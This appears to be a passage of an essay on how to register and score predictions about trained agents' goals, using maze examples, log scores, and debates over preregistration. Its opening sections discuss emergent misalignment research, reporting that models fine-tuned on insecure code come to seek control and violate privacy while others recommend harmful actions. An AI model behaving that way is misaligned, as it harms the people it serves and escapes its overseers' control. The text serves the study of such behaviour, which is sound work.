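A survey of this kind limits how plausible researchers could have found later explanations before the result. If they gave the result a probability of 5%, they can't have given a prior above 5.6% to an explanation that makes it 90% probable, because 0.9 times any higher prior would exceed 5%. The same limit applies to the combined prior of all such explanations. Their combined probability may be high after the result, but the survey doesn't show how to divide it among them.

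Researchers may also have held a belief that implied the result without noticing the implication. In that case the survey shows only that the implication wasn't obvious. Either way, anyone who now says the result was to be expected from how language models learn should explain why so few researchers expected it when asked.

One later explanation of Betley and colleagues' result is that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried to prove this by comparing models' outputs and internal activity before and after the fine-tuning. The explanation was fitted to the original result, but it suggests that harmless training might have a similar effect if it is unusual enough. Gupta and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments of this kind, training a small model on unpopular tastes in art and design or on toilet-themed text.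 The model's coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time in the first experiment and 4.5% in the second.

Those rates fit the erosion hypothesis and are hard to reconcile with the view that a model has to learn bad intentions from its training data. But they are low enough that the scoring method matters. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Defenders of the erosion hypothesis also have to explain why training on secure code didn't do the same damage.

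Another explanation is that a general tendency to misbehave is easier for a network to learn than a tendency to misbehave only in code. *Follow the Gradient* describes work from 2026 that found a similar internal pattern in models fine-tuned on different harmful data. If these models had all learned the same general tendency, one might expect them to misbehave in similar ways. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. One could keep the explanation by adding that the training data affect how the tendency appears, but that addition would be fitted to this result and would need its own test.

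*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the existing explanations make competing predictions, but nobody can compare them directly because each is supported by results from different models, data and training methods. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful set of training data with a harmless one. Supporters of each explanation could now predict which of the eight should increase, and by how much, before anyone trains a model on a new set of data.

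## How should a prediction about an agent's goal be recorded and scored?

A forecast settles little if people can argue after the test about what it meant. Readers of Turner's forecast about the maze-solving mouse had no dated text to check, and almost any mix of going to the cheese and going to the corner would have satisfied one version of it. Registration means publishing a dated prediction before anyone knows the result. It gives readers a text to check, but how many results would satisfy the prediction still depends on what it contains.

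### A vague forecast and a precise one

Suppose an agent has learned to reach a yellow star in mazes. Two researchers, Leo and Mira, want to know what it will do in mazes that contain a yellow cup and a red star. Leo registers one sentence: "The agent cares more about colour than shape, so it will tend to go for yellow things." Mira registers the entries in the middle column of the table. The last column shows what Leo could do after seeing the result.

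| Item | Mira's registration | What Leo's sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The copy of the network saved at the end of training | He could report whichever saved copy liked yellow best |
| Test situations | Ten mazes from a named generator, with both objects equally far from the start | He could choose mazes where the cup is nearer |
| Goal | To reach the yellow object, whatever its shape | He could count a yellow floor tile as a yellow thing |
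| Auxiliary assumptions | The agent sees both objects and can tell red from yellow | He could say it overlooked the cup |
| Rival hypotheses | It wants stars (takes the cup in 10% of mazes), or has no preference (50%) | He could ignore them |
| Probability of each behaviour | Cup 90%, star 10% | He could call six cups out of ten a success |
| Incompetence | If it reaches neither object in 200 steps, a new maze replaces that one, and three such runs void the test | He could put every visit to the star down to clumsiness |

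Leo could do any of this without being dishonest. Each move would seem reasonable to someone who had just watched the test, and he may not remember that he originally meant something else.

Mira's registration still has a gap. If the yellow cup is brighter than the red star, an agent drawn to bright objects would behave the same way. She should either match their brightness or record that her test can't separate the two goals. She should also run the agent in mazes that contain only a red star. If it can't find one, it may be going to the cup only because it can't see the star. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained were much better at seeing a yellow gem than a green line.

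Ledgerwood argues that registering predictions and registering an analysis plan serve independent purposes. *Reply to Ledgerwood* answers that predictions are inert without analysis plans. Mira's figure of 90% supports the reply, because nobody could check that figure without knowing which runs count. TurnTrout's questionnaire about the mouse also addressed which runs count.

Predictions about language models require a longer list of details to record. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that covers the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the limit on retries, and how researchers will handle refusals and garbled answers. If a company runs the model, researchers should also record when they used it, because the company may change the model without changing its name. If another model grades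 the answers, researchers should record its version and instructions too.

Vaccaro also asks for the history of pilot tests. Somebody who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected result, even if they did nothing wrong. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen influence their estimates. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could even select versions in which three models from different families agreed, which would make the result look robust.

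### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the agent takes the yellow cup in nine of the ten mazes and the red star in one. A standard way to score a forecast is to add up the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. A forecast that gives the cup a probability of p in every maze scores

9 ln p + ln(1 − p).

All scores are negative or zero, and higher is better. The table also shows what three forecasts would have scored if the agent had taken the cup in ten mazes or in eight.

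| Forecast for the cup | Ten of ten | Nine of ten | Eight of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.93 | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| 0.9 (Mira) | −1.05 | −3.25 | −5.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | −4.70 | −9.29 |

Raising e to the difference between two scores gives the ratio of the probabilities that the forecasts assigned to the result. Mira's score is 3.68 higher than that of the 0.5 forecast ("no preference"), so her forecast gave the result about 40 times the probability. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally plausible should now favour hers by 40 to 1. Her forecast also gave the result about 4 times the probability that the overconfident forecast of 0.99 did. If the agent had taken the star once more, the 0.99 forecast would have given the result less than a tenth of the probability that the 0.5 forecast did.

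Counting correct calls would miss these differences, since anyone who gives the cup a probability above 0.5 makes the same call in every maze. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is 0.9 can expect to score −0.33 per maze by reporting 0.9, compared with −0.36 for reporting 0.8 and −0.47 for reporting 0.99.

Leo's forecast has no score because "tend to" isn't a number. If he claimed afterwards to have meant 0.9, he would match Mira's score, but anyone would pick 0.9 after seeing nine cups out of ten, because no other fixed probability scores as well. A fairer way to score someone without a forecast is to treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and update after each maze. This gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/110, for a score of −4.70. Mira's advance commitment to 0.9 gave the sequence about four times that probability,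 while the forecast of 0.99 gave it about the same probability.

A single probability per maze can also misrepresent what a forecaster thinks. Suppose a third researcher, Sana, is 70% sure that the agent wants yellow objects, in which case it will take the cup in 95% of mazes. Otherwise she thinks it wants stars and will take the cup in only 5%. Her probability for the cup in any one maze is 0.68, and registering only that number would score −4.61. But Sana expects the mazes to resemble one another, because the agent has the same goal in all of them. If she registers both goals, the observed sequence has a probability of

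0.7 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05⁹ × 0.95 = 0.022,

which scores −3.81. A registration should therefore state how probable each goal is, and how probable each behaviour is under that goal.

### Registrations in recent AI experiments

Some recent AI experiments have recorded predictions in advance, though not about an agent's goal. *Natural Ungrokking* recorded predictions about the rules that a language model retains. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted that a quantity it calls α* would be 0.435, give or take 0.03. For a second experiment, it listed the predictions of three hypotheses in a table. A numerical range makes a forecast easy to judge, but here a result of 0.464 would count as a success and 0.466 as a failure. Giving a probability for each possible result would avoid this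 sharp cutoff.

The study recorded the time of each registration and a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone edited the text. It acknowledges that these records are local, not held in a third party's registry, so readers have to trust the dates. Publishing the fingerprints at the time would have let readers verify the dates without revealing the predictions. The study also lists unregistered predictions, which it says were calculated after the group experiments using only measurements of single agents. These are use-novel if that account is right, but readers have no other evidence that it is.

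### A motive to tamper with the data

Registration shows that a prediction came before the data. Dellsén considers that order a reason to trust the data less, because a researcher who has made a prediction wants it to succeed and may distort the data to fit it.

The distortion may be unintentional. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays don't exist. Dellsén also cites Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by 3 to 1 in one experiment. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of Mendel's data to match the theory, though he suspected an assistant. In surveys, about 2% of scientists admit to having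 fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% say they know of colleagues who have.

To get from doubts about data to doubts about a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule devised by Richard Jeffrey for uncertain evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H if the data are accurate) × P(accurate) + P(H if they are not) × P(not accurate).

Suppose a reader would give "the agent wants yellow" a probability of 0.8 if certain that the report of nine cups was accurate, and 0.3 if certain that it was not. If the reader thinks the report is 98% likely to be accurate when the researcher had no hypothesis, but only 90% likely when she had predicted the result, the probability that the agent wants yellow is 0.79 without the prediction and 0.75 with it. This disadvantage of prediction is small, and prediction may have larger advantages. Dellsén expects prediction and accommodation to each have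 some advantage in most cases, and sees no general way to tell which advantage is greater.

Dellsén allows exceptions for data you gathered yourself and for data that others can very easily check. Dellsén thinks easily checked data are becoming rarer in science. Such data are common in work on small agents, because anyone with a copy of the agent can rerun it. But a company may be the only one able to run its language model, and it may profit from a favourable result. Public weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) are also less of a safeguard when a test takes hundreds of thousands of runs, as AISI's did.

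Choi (2024), in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, replies that people who accommodate data may also favour a hypothesis because it is simple or surprising and so easier to publish. Choi adds that registration commits researchers to a plan for collecting and analysing data, and that journals requiring it often require open data too, which helps others catch fraud. A reviewer objected that this last benefit comes from the open data, not from registration. Choi answered that it is enough if the two usually go together, because Dellsén's argument is also only about what a prediction indicates. The reviewer's point matters more when deciding what to ask of a laboratory. Registration alone wouldn't stop Mira from reporting nine cups when there were six, but others could catch this if they had a public copy of the agent.

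### Choosing the test to suit the forecast

Tests that anyone can rerun make it easier for Mira to cheat in another way, because she can run them herself before she registers. An agent with no preference takes the cup in at least nine of ten mazes about 1% of the time. If she secretly tried fifty sets of ten mazes on such an agent, she would have a 42% chance of finding at least one set with that result, which she could then register as her test. She could rule this out by registering only the generator and taking its starting number from a public lottery held afterwards.

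A lottery can't make the design itself fair. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) describes "pre-hacking", in which researchers register whichever legitimate design is most likely to give a publishable result. A drug company, for example, might register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Mira might similarly put the cup on the right because she knows that agents of this kind usually turn right at the first junction. Placing the objects at random would prevent that, but she can't randomise everything. Somebody who favours a rival hypothesis should therefore choose some of the test mazes, and if the agent is public they can do so without her permission.

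Maziarz also considers whole fields, where if many teams register the same test, some will probably succeed by luck, like some of the thousand forecasters in the ten-maze test. If the teams that failed never published, readers could look for the failures in a public register but not in the journals. Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the registrations in one large repository remain unpublished.

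### Is registration worth the trouble?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its model matches the theory. Registration doesn't improve the match, and they see little reason to expect it to produce better theories. Someone could register a prediction that the agent will take the cup in 90% of mazes, give the irrelevant reason that its training ended on a Tuesday, and score as well as Mira.

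In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers goes through an earlier version of that paper sentence by sentence. He agrees that registration can't make up for a weak theory, but says its purpose is to protect researchers from their own hindsight. A theory strong enough to determine the whole analysis would make registration unnecessary, but he doubts that psychology has one. Even astrophysicists sometimes hide data from the people doing the analysis. Theories of what trained agents want determine much less of the analysis than astrophysical theories do, so his reply seems right for goal hypotheses. Still, the Tuesday forecast shows that a good score supports the forecaster's reasons only if plausible rival reasons led to different forecasts.

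Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that critics can judge whether a test meets Popper's criteria for severity from the published argument, without knowing when anybody thought of the hypothesis. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. He also wanted an accepted rival hypothesis that predicted something different. However, critics have to estimate how probable the result would have been without the hypothesis, and knowing the result can distort that estimate. Writing the estimate down before seeing the result therefore helps even on Popper's view of severity.

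Rubin's other objection concerns changes of plan. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, say that researchers need good judgement to respect both their plan and what actually happened. Rubin replies that if a procedure permits changes in response to the data, nobody can know how often it would lead to a false conclusion. Suppose Mira finds a fault in the maze where the agent took the star, and leaves that maze out. Her lead over the coin toss rises from 40:1 to about 198:1. The fault may be real, but she might not have looked for one if the agent had taken the cup. She should report both figures. She could also, as Rubin mentions, register a computer program that applies her rules for excluding mazes and calculates the score. This is easier when testing agents than when testing people, because the test is already a program.

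Rubin, in *preregistration criticisms*, would prefer more "contemporary transparency", which lets others examine the data from perspectives nobody planned. For an agent that anyone can run, this seems at least as useful as registration, since critics can test a rival hypothesis about its goal the day they think of it. It is less useful when outsiders see only a company's summary.

In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo (2026) defends registration because it helps others judge how severe a test was, but she doesn't think every good test needs it. Her search for the car that dented her Camaro, for example, was a severe test though it wasn't registered. Mayo also sees a tension between calls for registration and measures of evidence based on ratios of probabilities, such as the 40 to 1 above. That ratio is the same whether Mira planned ten mazes or stopped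 after ten because she was ahead. With ordinary significance tests, by contrast, a researcher who may stop at any time can eventually reject a true hypothesis.

The ratio offers some protection against this. If the agent chooses at random, the chance that Mira's forecast will ever lead the coin toss by 40 to 1 is at most 1 in 40, however long she continues. But that limit holds only if she fixed the 0.9 before she started. Registration lets others check that she did.

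### Held-out data as a cheaper substitute

Many researchers form a hypothesis about an agent only after watching it. They can still test the hypothesis on recordings they have held out, as Hanna did with fifty of the warehouse levels. Machine learning has long relied on such checks, but Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments with AI agents often lack an equivalent, because researchers write the prompts specially for the experiment and the experiment is itself the evaluation.

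Which cases researchers hold out matters more than how many. Hanna's held-out levels couldn't separate the lamp from the brightest patch of floor, and a random half of Mira's mazes couldn't separate yellow from brightness. Mira would learn more by holding out a whole kind of maze, such as those with a dim cup and a bright star. Brown and Young similarly fitted their model to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

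Readers also have to believe that she didn't look at the recordings. A colleague could keep them for her, or swap the labels "cup" and "star" at random in the data, so that she had to decide which runs to exclude without knowing which choice would help her. Wagenmakers recommends blinded analysis of this general kind as an alternative to registration. She can use the held-out mazes only once, because if she revises her hypothesis after checking it against them, they become part of the data she fitted.

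If anyone can run the agent, new mazes are better than held-out ones because they are easy to produce and nobody can have seen the results. Held-out data are more valuable when nobody can repeat the runs. For example, if a company withdraws a language model, saved conversations may be the only remaining evidence of how the model behaved. A researcher could read half of them, register a probability for each behaviour in the other half, and score the forecast the same way as Mira's.
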